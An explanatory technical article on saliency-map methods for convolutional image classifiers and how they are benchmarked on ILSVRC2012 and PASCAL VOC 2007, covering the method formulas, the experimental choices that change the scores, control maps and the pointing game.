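# Benchmarking saliency explanation methods on ILSVRC2012 and PASCAL VOC 2007

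## What saliency maps are and what the two datasets contain

A saliency map is a grid of numbers, one per image location, that shows how much each location mattered to an image classifier's score for a class. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap over the photograph. They use these maps because the classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which compute their outputs using millions of learned weights that nobody can interpret directly. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 methods in *Explaining by Removing*, not all of them for images, that remove part of the input and record what happens to the output. Saliency methods often disagree. For the same photograph and network, one may mark a dog's muzzle, another the whole dog, and another scattered points along every edge in the picture.

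To choose among saliency methods, researchers score their maps on standard photograph datasets. They often use ILSVRC2012, the 1,000-class subset of the ImageNet database, and PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 classes and often several objects in an image. Interpreting the scores requires knowing what the classifier outputs, how each method computes its maps, and what the annotators recorded in each dataset.

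### Class scores and confidence

A convolutional network receives a photograph as an array of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer before it and produces a stack of feature maps, one per filter (each is also called a channel). A feature map is itself a small grid, with high values where a particular pattern, say fur or a wheel rim, occurs in the image. The last layers combine the feature maps into one number per class, the class score $S^c$. A function called softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one:

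$$Y^c = \frac{\exp(S^c)}{\sum_k \exp(S^k)}$$

The classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the target class, the class whose score the map is meant to explain. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph class scores of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for car. The exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 20.1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. If someone paints over the cat and its class score falls to 0 while the dog's stays at 5, confidence in "dog" rises to 0.987, although the evidence for the dog has not changed. Confidence always depends on the scores of the other classes, and so do several of the benchmark scores, which are based on it.

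Softmax suits images with one label. For VOC, where a photograph may show both a horse and its rider, researchers usually take a network trained on ImageNet and retrain part of it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, retrained only the output layer, with a loss that treats each of the 20 classes as a separate yes-or-no question, so the probabilities need not add up to one.

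A saliency map is specific to an image, a network and a target class, so changing the target class should change the map. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) illustrates this with a VOC photograph of several sheep, in which a ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer network) detected a cow as well as sheep. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white animals, while the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, which suggests that the network had misclassified it as a cow.

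The formulas below amount to different definitions of what it means for a location to have "mattered", though the heatmaps don't show this. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, complain that most methods do not start from a definition of importance, and that the methods' inventors justify them afterwards by showing that the maps fall on the right object or that disturbing the marked region has a large effect.

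### Gradient maps and the CAM methods

The oldest of the methods in the usual result tables is the plain gradient. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman introduced it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) as an "image-specific class saliency map". The gradient is the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel value: how fast $S^c$ would change if one nudged that pixel a little. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three slopes, and the map keeps the largest in absolute size:

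$$L^c_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} \left| \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial x_{ij,\text{colour}}} \right|$$

The resulting map has the full resolution of the image and is so speckled that Zhang and colleagues blurred it slightly before scoring it. Because the map shows absolute values, a change at a bright point may either raise or lower the class score. The gradient also measures only the effect of small changes. If a network's response to a wheel is already at its maximum, small changes to the wheel have no effect and the gradient there is close to zero, even though removing the wheel might ruin the prediction. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two related methods that appear as extra rows in many tables, change how the gradient is passed back through the layers and produce cleaner maps with similarly fine detail.

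Class activation mapping, or CAM, starts from the other end of the network. Bolei Zhou, Aditya Khosla and colleagues described it in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). It needs a network of a certain build, in which the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling (each feature map $A^k$ shrinks to its average value) and a single layer of weights $w^c_k$ then turns those averages into class scores. With $Z$ for the number of cells in a feature map, and leaving aside any constant term,

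$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}}_{L^c_{ij}}$$

The map comes from swapping the order of the two sums. The quantity under the brace has one value per location, and the average of these values over all locations is exactly the class score. Few other saliency maps have this property. A network without this architecture must have its final layers replaced and retrained, so the explanation is then of a different network. The map is also very coarse. In GoogLeNet, one of the networks Zhang and colleagues tested, it has 7 cells along the shorter side of the image.

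Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction. They kept the weighted sum of feature maps and replaced the trained weights with averaged gradients:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

For each feature map, Grad-CAM computes how fast the class score would rise if the map's values rose, averages that rate over all the map's cells, and uses the average as the weight of the whole map. It then sums the weighted maps and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, on the assumption that negative locations probably belong to other classes. On a network with the architecture CAM requires, the weights match CAM's up to a constant factor. On other networks, Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one partial backward pass, but no retraining. The resulting map shows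 one or two smooth blobs. With VGG-16, the 16-layer network used in most of the published comparisons, the last convolutional layer yields a 14 by 14 grid, so 196 values must cover about 50,000 pixels.

It is easy to differentiate the wrong quantity when re-implementing Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues use the class score before softmax, but *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) restates the formula with the confidence $Y^c$. The two versions can give different maps for the same image because the gradient of the confidence also contains a term for every other class. For example, covering a cat in the image can raise the model's confidence in "dog".

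Grad-CAM++ corrects a fault in Grad-CAM's averaging step. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) explains the fault with a toy example in which a network decides whether an object is present, using three feature maps of 80 cells each. Each map responds to a different part of the object, with a 1 where its pattern occurs and a 0 elsewhere, and the gradient is assumed to have the same values. The first part covers 15 cells, the second 4 and the third 2, so Grad-CAM's averages are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. All three parts contribute equally per cell, yet the smallest comes out less than a seventh as bright as the largest because it covers fewer cells. The same would happen if two dogs, one near the camera and one far away, excited different feature maps.

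The remedy is to give each cell's gradient its own coefficient before summing, and to use only positive gradients:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

Here $Y^c$ is the exponential of the class score, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose because it is easy to differentiate repeatedly. If each coefficient is one divided by the number of active cells, all three weights in the toy example become 1 and the parts light up equally. The method's actual coefficients come from second and third derivatives. For the usual networks they simplify to $1/(2 + gT)$, where $g$ is the slope of the class score at the cell and $T$ is the sum of the whole feature map. With the toy numbers, this gives weights in the ratio 0.88 to 0.67 to 0.50, so the method greatly reduces the bias towards large parts but doesn't eliminate it. Its maps have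 the same coarse grid as Grad-CAM's and tend to cover more of the object, or more of the objects if there are several.

Wang and colleagues distrusted the gradients altogether. In one photograph they found that the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight, 0.035, did less for the class score when they showed the network only the region it marks than two others with weights of 0.027 and 0.021. Their Score-CAM therefore measures each feature map's contribution by trying it out. It enlarges feature map $A^k$ to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and feeds the product to the network:

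$$C_k = f^c\big(x \circ \mathrm{rescale}(A^k)\big) - f^c(x_{\text{baseline}}), \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \quad \alpha_k = \frac{\exp(C_k)}{\sum_j \exp(C_j)}$$

The map is again a coarse, smooth blob, because it combines the same feature maps with different weights. Computing it takes one forward pass per feature map, which can mean hundreds of passes (a middle layer of GoogLeNet has 528 channels). The Score-CAM paper defines $f^c$ inconsistently, as a probability in its notation section and as the class score before softmax in its pseudo-code. The difference matters because, in Wang and colleagues' example image of a dog and a cat, the pre-softmax version marked both animals when the target class was the cat.

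### Excitation Backprop

Zhang and colleagues took yet another route down through the network. Excitation Backprop puts a probability of 1 on the target class at the top and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below, then shares each of those portions out again, and so on down. A neuron $i$ passes its portion to neuron $j$ beneath it according to

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{a_j\, w_{ji}}{\sum_{j':\, w_{j'i} \ge 0} a_{j'}\, w_{j'i}} \quad \text{if } w_{ji} \ge 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

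where $a_j$ is the lower neuron's activation and $w_{ji}$ the weight between the two. Say a neuron has three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, 1 and −0.4. The first two products are both 1, so each of these inputs receives half of the portion. The third gets nothing, however active it is, because its weight is negative. Zhang and colleagues stop at some intermediate layer, add up the portions over the channels at each location, and call the total the marginal winning probability, or MWP. The MWP map is a two-dimensional histogram of probability, never negative. It is coarse if one stops high in the network and finer if one goes further down.

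Plain MWP has trouble when two animals share most of their features. In a photograph with a zebra and an elephant, the MWP map for "elephant" still partly covered the zebra. The contrastive version, c-MWP, adds an imaginary "non-elephant" output whose weights are those of "elephant" with the signs reversed. It subtracts the map for this output from the "elephant" map, which cancels whatever supports both, and keeps the positive values. The resulting map is a tight spot on the part of the object that most distinguishes its class, and often covers little else of the object. Such a method will do well on tests that require a single point on the target and badly on tests that require the target's full extent.

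### Maps from masked images

The last two methods mask parts of the image and build the map from the network's resulting outputs. Covert and colleagues classify both as removal-based methods, which differ in how they remove parts of the input, which output they record and how they summarize the effect.

RISE removes parts at random and needs nothing from the network except its confidence. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount, and multiply the image by it, so that some patches go dark. They record the network's confidence and repeat the procedure with $N$ random masks. The saliency map is the average of the masks, weighted by the confidence each one left standing:

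$$L^c(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Y^c(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda)$$

The value at pixel $\lambda$ is the expected confidence when that pixel is visible and the visibility of the others is random. If confidence averages 0.6 over the masks that show the goldfish's head and 0.3 over those that show a patch of gravel, the map's values there are about 0.6 and 0.3. Even if the gravel is irrelevant, its value is not zero, because an irrelevant pixel gets roughly the average confidence over all masks. RISE maps are smooth and somewhat cloudy, with background values above zero, and two runs differ slightly because the masks are random.

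Extremal perturbations replace the random search with a directed one, which follows gradients back through the network and so, unlike RISE, needs access to its internals. Fong and colleagues fix an area, say 10% of the image, and look for the smooth mask of that area which, with everything outside it blurred, gives the highest class score:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m}\; S^c(m \otimes x) \quad \text{subject to } m \text{ smooth and covering a fraction } a \text{ of the image}$$

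Fong and colleagues do this for areas from 5% to 80% and take the smallest whose class score reaches that of the original photograph. Fixing the area is the main advance on an earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi, which traded off the mask's size, smoothness and effect in one formula, so that nobody could say what a given trade-off meant. The smoothness requirement also matters, because an unrestricted search tends to find abnormal patterns that fool the network without showing how it normally behaves. The resulting map is nearly all ones and zeros, so it has no single highest point. For tests that need one, Fong and colleagues add up the masks for several areas and blur the sum.

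The effect of these differences in shape depends on the benchmark. Some tests use only the ranking of the values, so a high minimum value does not affect the result. Others multiply the image by the map, so the minimum, the spread and any rescaling determine how much of the photograph remains visible.

### ILSVRC2012

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was an annual contest that began in 2010 and used a subset of ImageNet. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the organisers retired the classification track after 2017, when the winner's error had dropped below 2.5%. The 2012 edition is still a standard source of training images for classifiers and of test images for saliency maps.

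*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ILSVRC2012 has 1,431,167 images in 1,000 classes. About 1.2 million are for training and about 50,000, or 50 per class, are for validation. The organisers kept the test labels hidden, so the validation images are the natural choice for labelled photographs that the network was not trained on. No class contains another, but many are similar. For example, "boxer" and "bull mastiff" are separate classes, as are many other dog breeds. A network may need only the head to tell those two apart, so a saliency map confined to the head could be entirely correct.

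Each ILSVRC2012 image has one label, and objects of other classes have no label or box. Annotators drew a rectangular bounding box around every instance of the labelled class in the validation and test images, but only in part of the training set. The challenge supplied no object outlines, so a saliency map can only be checked against rectangles, which include background at the corners. Russakovsky and colleagues describe how the organisers dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach" when they added a localisation task in 2011, because it was unclear where in the picture the beach was. The remaining classes are things that can be boxed. Zhang and colleagues treat the label as naming the dominant object in the picture, which is a fair rule of thumb because the labelled object in a typical ILSVRC photograph tends to be large and near the middle.

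### PASCAL VOC 2007

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge is older and much smaller than ILSVRC2012. Everingham and Winn (2007), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, list 9,963 images with 24,640 annotated objects, or about 2.5 per image. The 20 classes are broad: person, six animals, seven vehicles and six household objects such as bottle, sofa and potted plant. All dog breeds, for example, share a single class.

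| | ILSVRC2012 | PASCAL VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,431,167 | 9,963 |
| Classes | 1,000 | 20 |
| Training images | about 1.2 million | 2,501 |
| Validation images | about 50,000 | 2,510 |
| Test images | the remainder, labels hidden | 4,952, labels public |
| Labels per image | one | every listed class present |
| Boxes | labelled class only; all validation and test images, some training images | objects of all 20 classes, all images |
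| Outlines | none from the organisers | 422 of the 5,011 training and validation images |

Annotators drew boxes around objects of all 20 classes wherever they occurred, which makes VOC valuable for testing saliency maps. If a photograph contains a dog and a sofa, a method can produce a map for each class, and a method that marks the dog in both maps is not distinguishing between the classes. Based on the counts in the development kit, training and validation images contain an average of nearly one and a half classes. Many images show only one class, so only some can be used for this test.

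The classes are very unbalanced. Of the 2,510 validation images, 983 contain people and 48 contain sheep, and the test split has about the same proportions. Averaging a benchmark score over images therefore weights it heavily towards people, while averaging over classes gives the few sheep images as much total weight as all the images of people.

Object size and position vary more in VOC than in ILSVRC, but the exact centre of a VOC test image still falls on or very near an object of the class in question more than half the time, averaged over the classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the centre as a control map. Because large objects make their test trivial, they also report results on a "difficult" subset, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and another class is present. This subset is different from the VOC annotators' earlier "difficult" flag, which marks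 individual objects that are hard to recognise without their surroundings, whatever their size. Another flag, "truncated", marks objects that the box does not cover in full, such as a person visible only from the waist up.

VOC provides object outlines for only a small part of the collection, 422 training and validation images. Each outline has a border about five pixels wide where the annotators assigned no class. The other images have only bounding boxes, which can contain more background than object, as with a bicycle.

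Results labelled "VOC 2007" come from different images depending on the test. Tests of confidence use the validation split. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, for example, retrained a VGG-16 on the 2,501 training images and scored their maps on the validation images. The pointing game, which counts a hit when a map's highest point falls on the annotated object, uses the 4,952-image test split, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues and of Fong and colleagues. The two kinds of test also usually use differently trained networks.

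### Faithfulness, localisation and usefulness

A benchmark on these images can be used to answer three different questions, and researchers often answer one in place of another. Petsiuk and colleagues mention a network that detects cows by the grass around them. In a photograph of a cow in a meadow, blanking out the cow would barely change such a network's confidence, while blanking out the grass would make it drop sharply. Given this photograph, one saliency method might produce a map that highlights the grass, and another a map that shows a neat silhouette of the cow.

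Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used to make its prediction. If a model recognizes a cow by the surrounding grass, a map that highlights the grass is faithful and one that highlights the cow's silhouette is not. Faithfulness tests change the image and measure how the model's confidence responds. For average drop, the model is shown only the highlighted region. For the deletion and insertion scores, pixels are removed or restored in order of importance. None of these tests requires an annotator to mark where the cow is.

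Localisation is how well a map coincides with the object that people annotated. This measure reverses the earlier ranking, since the silhouette fits the box and the grass map misses it. The pointing game and the box-overlap scores both measure localisation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that agreement with boxes may not reflect what drove the network's decision, and Petsiuk and colleagues call localisation "merely a proxy". Older work was less cautious. Selvaraju and colleagues include localising the target category among their criteria for a good visual explanation, so a map that does this counts as better by definition.

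Localisation is still some evidence of a map's quality. If a network reliably separates zebras from elephants whatever the background, it must be using the animals, so a map for "elephant" that highlights the zebra is probably bad. This inference assumes that the network is reliable across backgrounds, but usually nobody has checked this for an ordinary classifier trained on photographs with typical backgrounds.

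Usefulness is how much a map improves what a person can do, such as predicting the model's next answer or correcting it. Someone who has seen and understood the grass map can predict that the network will miss a cow on a beach and may report a cow in an empty field. A perfectly faithful map may still teach a viewer nothing if it looks like speckle. Neither ILSVRC2012 nor VOC 2007 contains any record of people working with maps, so a test of usefulness has to bring in human subjects and measure how well they perform a task, not which map they prefer. Most viewers would probably prefer a map showing the silhouette of the cow, which would lead them to expect, wrongly, that the network will recognize a cow on a beach.

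## Choosing the model, the class, the layer and the images

Before computing any score, researchers choose a network, a target class for each image, a layer to read the saliency map from, a way of resizing and rescaling the map, and a set of images. Each choice changes the scores, sometimes by more than the difference between two saliency methods.

### The network

Most comparisons use VGG-16 because earlier ones did, which is the reason Chattopadhyay and colleagues give. A new result on VGG-16 can therefore be compared with many older ones. Its last convolutional layer also has a finer grid (14 by 14) than ResNet-50's (7 by 7) for the same 224-pixel input. However, VGG-16 is less accurate than ResNet-50 and lacks the architecture that the original CAM requires. ResNet-50 has that architecture, so CAM applies without retraining.

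Scores based on confidence depend heavily on the network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured average drop, the mean percentage of confidence lost when the network sees only the masked image, for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. From the least to the most accurate network, the drops were 83% and 63% on AlexNet, 47% and 37% on VGG-16, and 30% and 29% on ResNet-50. Because the drop shrinks as accuracy rises, a new method's 32% on ResNet-50 is no improvement on Grad-CAM++'s 37% on VGG-16.

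A single component of the network can determine whether a technique works. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) blurred the maps produced by gradient × input, which multiplies each input value by its gradient. On VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, more blurring made the maps better at locating objects. On a ResNet, blurring did not systematically improve them. VGG-19 has no batch normalisation (layers that recentre the activations around zero), and when Rao and colleagues tested a version that does, the improvement disappeared there too.

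Vision transformers are a third option. They cut the image into patches and pass information between the patches through attention layers, so they have no convolutional feature maps. RISE works on them unchanged because it needs only the confidence. A CAM method requires choosing which patch activations to use in place of feature maps, which adds another difference between papers. Testing on transformers makes sense if people use them, but the results can't be compared with those in the older tables. Rao and colleagues tested seven networks, and Poppi, Cornia and colleagues tested six in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021), all of them convolutional.

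### Retraining for VOC

The multi-label loss that researchers use to retrain ImageNet networks for VOC gives each class its own probability:

$$Y^c = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-S^c)}$$

In the earlier example, painting over the cat raised the softmax confidence in "dog". Here, if the dog's class score stays at 5, the confidence stays at 0.993. This removes one way for confidence to change without a change in the evidence.

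There is less agreement on how much of the network to retrain. Zhang and colleagues retrained only the output layer for simplicity, because they were not concerned with classification accuracy. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) used networks with retrained fully connected layers. Retraining only the output layer keeps the feature maps identical to those of the ImageNet network, so the same features are tested on both datasets. Retraining more layers should give a better classifier, which matters for localisation tests. If the network cannot recognise a chair, its map for "chair" may highlight any part of the image, and the saliency method may score poorly because of the classifier's failure.

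The retraining images must also not overlap with the scored ones. Scoring maps on the VOC validation split therefore leaves only the training images for retraining, while scoring on the test split leaves both the training and validation images.

### The predicted or the annotated class

The predicted class is the natural choice for a faithfulness test, because the test concerns the network's actual output, right or wrong. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use this class. Localisation tests need the annotated class, because the predicted class may have no box to compare the map with. Zhang and colleagues therefore produce one map for each annotated class in a VOC image. "The predicted class" is also ambiguous on VOC, because a multi-label network can predict several classes or none.

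When the annotated class is the one explained, misclassified images can add large percentages to average drop based on tiny changes in confidence. Wang and colleagues show a photograph to which VGG-16 assigned 49.6% confidence for "bull mastiff" and 0.2% for "tiger cat". If masking reduced the confidence in "tiger cat" from 0.2% to 0.1%, average drop would count a 50% loss, the same as for a fall from 80% to 40%. But maps may be most informative for misclassified images. For another photograph, labelled "bicycle" but classified as "person", Wang and colleagues compared the maps for the two classes to work out what had caused the error.

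For some methods, the choice of class hardly affects the map. Rebuffi and colleagues computed VGG-16 maps for 1,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the correlation between the map for the highest-confidence class and the map for the lowest-confidence class, which is almost certainly absent from the picture. For guided backpropagation and plain Excitation Backprop, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer. The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, c-MWP, had the correlation closest to zero of all the methods, which is desirable.

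### The layer

CAM methods conventionally compute their maps from the last convolutional layer, while the plain gradient is taken at the input pixels. Activations in later layers depend more on the class, but their grid is coarser than in early layers, where activations respond to edges and colours that many classes share.

Zhang and colleagues used held-out images to choose the layer for Excitation Backprop in each network, settling on the fourth pooling layer for VGG-16 and the second for GoogLeNet. They were right to use held-out images, because picking the layer that does best on the test images inflates the result. They also compared three GoogLeNet layers, with 56, 14 and 7 cells along the shorter side. No method's accuracy changed much between the first two. At the coarsest, c-MWP lost a little accuracy, while the gradient and deconvolution stopped producing meaningful maps because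 neither takes that layer's activations into account.

Rebuffi and colleagues systematically compared nine methods at several depths of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, scoring the maps with the pointing game on the VOC 2007 test images. Grad-CAM, plain Excitation Backprop and gradient × input did best at the end of the convolutional layers in both networks. The plain gradient did best at the second of ResNet-50's four stages and at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Rebuffi and colleagues write that the earliest layer was never the best, but their table lists the input as best for guided backpropagation on VGG-16.

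The choice of layer can affect the score as much as the choice of method. At its best layer in VGG-16, the plain gradient scored 86.6% on the full test set, the same as Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues had measured 76.0% for the gradient at the input of VGG-16. The two figures come from different implementations, so the layer may not account for the whole difference.

Grad-CAM works only at the last convolutional layer. At most of the earlier layers of ResNet-50, it did worse than pointing at the image centre. Rebuffi and colleagues trace this to its averaging step, which gives every location the same set of weights, so any difference between locations must come from the feature maps. If an early feature map responds to both dogs and cats, no single weight can make it mark only the cat. Methods that keep a separate gradient for each location do not have this problem.

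Combining the maps from all layers avoids having to choose one, but its effect on accuracy varies by method. With VGG-16, it raised the accuracy of gradient × input on the difficult subset from 74.5% to 77.4%. It lowered the accuracy of Grad-CAM on the full test from 86.6% to 80.6%, as expected when most of the combined maps are poor.

Rao and colleagues conclude more generally that a map read from the last convolutional layer explains only the part of the network above that layer, which is easier than explaining the whole network. They therefore compared methods at the same layers, using grids of four ImageNet photographs and measuring how much of the map's positive total fell in the correct quarter. At the input, gradient × input and integrated gradients (which averages gradients over a series of images between a blank one and the photograph) did little better than chance. At the last convolutional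 layer, both were about as good as Grad-CAM. If a table lists "gradient methods" at the input beside "CAM methods" at the last layer, the differences between their scores are therefore partly due to the choice of layer.

### Resizing, upsampling and rescaling

Photographs are rarely square, but most networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Wang and colleagues resize each image to that size, which distorts shapes. Poppi and colleagues resize and then crop to the centre, which preserves shapes but discards the edges. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, shrunk until its shorter side is 224, loses a quarter of its width this way. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by adapting the networks to accept images of any proportions.

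The coarse map must then be enlarged to the size of the image. Zhang and colleagues used bicubic interpolation, and Rao and colleagues used bilinear. With a 14 by 14 grid, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the position of the highest point within a cell depends on the interpolation and not on the network. Zhang and colleagues also blurred the three noisiest kinds of map, with a radius of 2% of the image's longer side, or 10 pixels for a photograph 500 pixels wide. Researchers who blur the maps of only some methods in a comparison should report it.

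Rescaling matters most for tests that multiply the image by the map. Suppose a map runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and has the value 0.3 at some location. Multiplying by the original map leaves 30% of the brightness there. Dividing the map by its maximum first leaves 50%, and min–max rescaling, which subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, leaves 25%. The ranking of the locations is the same in all three cases, but the network receives three different images. The result also depends on whether the multiplication comes before or after the average ImageNet colour is subtracted, a usual step in preparing images for the network. Multiplying before this step fades unimportant regions to black, while multiplying afterwards fades them to the average colour.

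### All the images or a sample

Poppi and colleagues score all 50,000 ILSVRC2012 validation images and object to random samples because nobody else can reproduce them. Wang and colleagues use 2,000 images drawn at random. *SS-CAM* (2020) and *IS-CAM* (2020), which describe two variants of Score-CAM, do the same with VGG-16.

A sample of 2,000 images estimates average drop more precisely than its size might suggest. Each image contributes a value between 0 and 100, so the standard deviation is at most 50 and the standard error of the mean is at most $50/\sqrt{2000} \approx 1.1$ points. With 50,000 images the limit is about 0.2 points. Sampling alone will therefore rarely move a result by more than two or three points, but many claimed improvements are no larger than that. For example, one version of SS-CAM kept more confidence than Score-CAM on 49.8% of its 2,000 images, which is not statistically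 distinguishable from 50%. Publishing the file names of the sample would address the objection about reproducibility.

Rao and colleagues used only images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each photograph in a grid would contain strong evidence for its own class. For one localisation test, Wang and colleagues dropped images in which the object filled more than half the frame or had more than one bounding box. Both filters suit their tests, but the results don't describe the validation set as a whole.

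### The same two methods in three papers

Together, these choices can have a large effect on the results. For Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16 and ILSVRC2012, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report average drops of 46.56 and 36.84, a gap of about 10 points. Poppi and colleagues report 66.42 and 32.88, a gap of about 34, while Wang and colleagues find a gap of only about 2.

| | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Poppi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
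|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 46.56 | 66.42 | 47.8 |
| Grad-CAM++, VGG-16 | 36.84 | 32.88 | 45.5 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 30.36 | 32.99 | not reported |
| Grad-CAM++, ResNet-50 | 28.90 | 12.82 | not reported |
| Source of VGG-16 weights | Caffe Model Zoo | not stated | PyTorch model zoo |
| Images | validation set | all 50,000 validation images | 2,000 random validation images |
| Resizing | not stated | resize and centre crop to 224 | resize to 224 |
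| Class explained | predicted | not stated | not stated |
| Masking | image times map | image times map | image times map, with half the pixels muted |

The first two papers both use the last convolutional layer, the same formula for average drop and the same way of masking the image. Most of the remaining entries are details that only one paper states, so they don't establish that the set-ups differed. Neither paper states how the maps were rescaled for this test. One definite difference is that Wang and colleagues muted half the pixels, so their figures measure something slightly different.

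Between the first paper and the second, Grad-CAM's drop on VGG-16 rose by 20 points while Grad-CAM++'s fell by 4. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's drop barely changed and Grad-CAM++'s fell by 16. Harder images or a weaker network would presumably have raised both methods' drops, so neither is enough to explain these changes, and the cause can't be identified from the papers alone. Grad-CAM++ does better in every comparison, but the size of its advantage depends on the set-up as much as on the method. Researchers proposing a new method should therefore always rerun the older methods themselves instead of copying figures from another paper.

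### Computing cost and software

Rerunning everything takes little compute for some methods, such as Grad-CAM, and much more for others. Score-CAM needs one forward pass per feature map, which at the last convolutional layer means 512 passes for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. RISE needs one pass per random mask, and Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks. On a machine that processes 1,000 images a second, 50,000 maps would take Score-CAM about 7 hours with VGG-16 and 28 hours with ResNet-50, and RISE about 14 hours with either. Using a sample of 2,000 images would divide these times by 25. Giving RISE fewer masks also saves time but makes its maps noisier, so a table may understate how well RISE performs because compute was limited.

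Long computing times have left gaps in published tables. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues wanted to include layer-wise relevance propagation, a method related to Excitation Backprop, in their pointing game. The available software ran only on CPUs and could take 30 seconds per map with VGG-16. They estimated that the maps needed for COCO, a larger dataset with 80 classes, would take over 950 hours on one machine, as there were about 116,000 of them. They therefore left out VGG-16 for that method on both VOC and COCO.

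Shared software removes some of the accidental differences. Rebuffi and colleagues used TorchRay, a PyTorch library, for their pointing game. According to *Benchmarking*, part of Facebook Research's TorchRay documentation, the library includes the pointing game, dataset loaders, and the networks from earlier papers converted to PyTorch, and it closely reproduces Zhang and colleagues' results. Users download the images themselves, and Facebook Research warns that slow methods may require a computer cluster. TorchRay's published results for RISE and extremal perturbations are averages over three runs. Quantus, another Python library, covers a broader range of evaluation scores but leaves the choice of network and images to the user. With either library, users should reproduce one published result before trusting new ones, and record the version because default settings can change between releases.

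### Control maps

A meaningless map can get a better average drop than real explanation methods. Poppi and colleagues showed this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, where it is 0, for every image and every network. On VGG-16, its average drop is 0.15%, against 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best of the real methods they tested.

Every results table should include control maps, which show how high a map can score without any information about the model. The right control depends on the test: the image centre for localisation, a map that hides almost nothing for tests that show the network a masked image, and a random order for tests that remove pixels in order. Controls should be resized, blurred and rescaled in the same way as the real maps. A test provides no support for a method that fails to beat the control, though beating it does not prove that a map is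 faithful.

### Details to state

Another group can repeat a comparison only if the paper gives:

- the architecture, the source of the weights, and the network's accuracy on the scored images
- for VOC, the layers, loss and images used in retraining
- whether the target class is the predicted or the annotated one, and how misclassified images count
- the exact layer, since "the last layer" of VGG-16 could mean a 14 by 14 grid before the final pooling or a 7 by 7 grid after it, and how the authors chose it
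- the resizing, cropping, interpolation and blur, the formula for rescaling the map, and whether masking comes before or after the colour correction
- the list of images and any filters
- the number of masks and runs for random methods, and the software version
- the scores of the control maps

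## The pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007

The pointing game tests localisation using only the highest point of each map. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2016 together with Excitation Backprop. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, attributes the game's wide adoption to its simplicity and reliability.

### From a map to a hit

On VOC 2007 the test runs over the 4,952 images of the test split:

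1. Pick an image and one of the annotated classes in it.
2. Compute the saliency map for that class, whatever the network itself predicted.
3. Find the map's highest point.
4. Count a hit if the point lies inside any box of that class or within 15 pixels of one, and a miss otherwise.
5. Repeat for every annotated class in every image, compute the accuracy for each class, and average the 20 accuracies.

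A photograph of a horse and its rider gives two trials, one for "horse" and one for "person". If the map for "person" peaks on the horse's head, the trial is a miss unless the head falls inside the rider's box.

Facebook Research writes the condition for a hit as follows, where $p$ is the highest point and $\Omega$ is the region inside the boxes of the class:

$$\text{hit if there is a point } p' \in \Omega \text{ with } \lVert p - p' \rVert \le 15 \text{ pixels}$$

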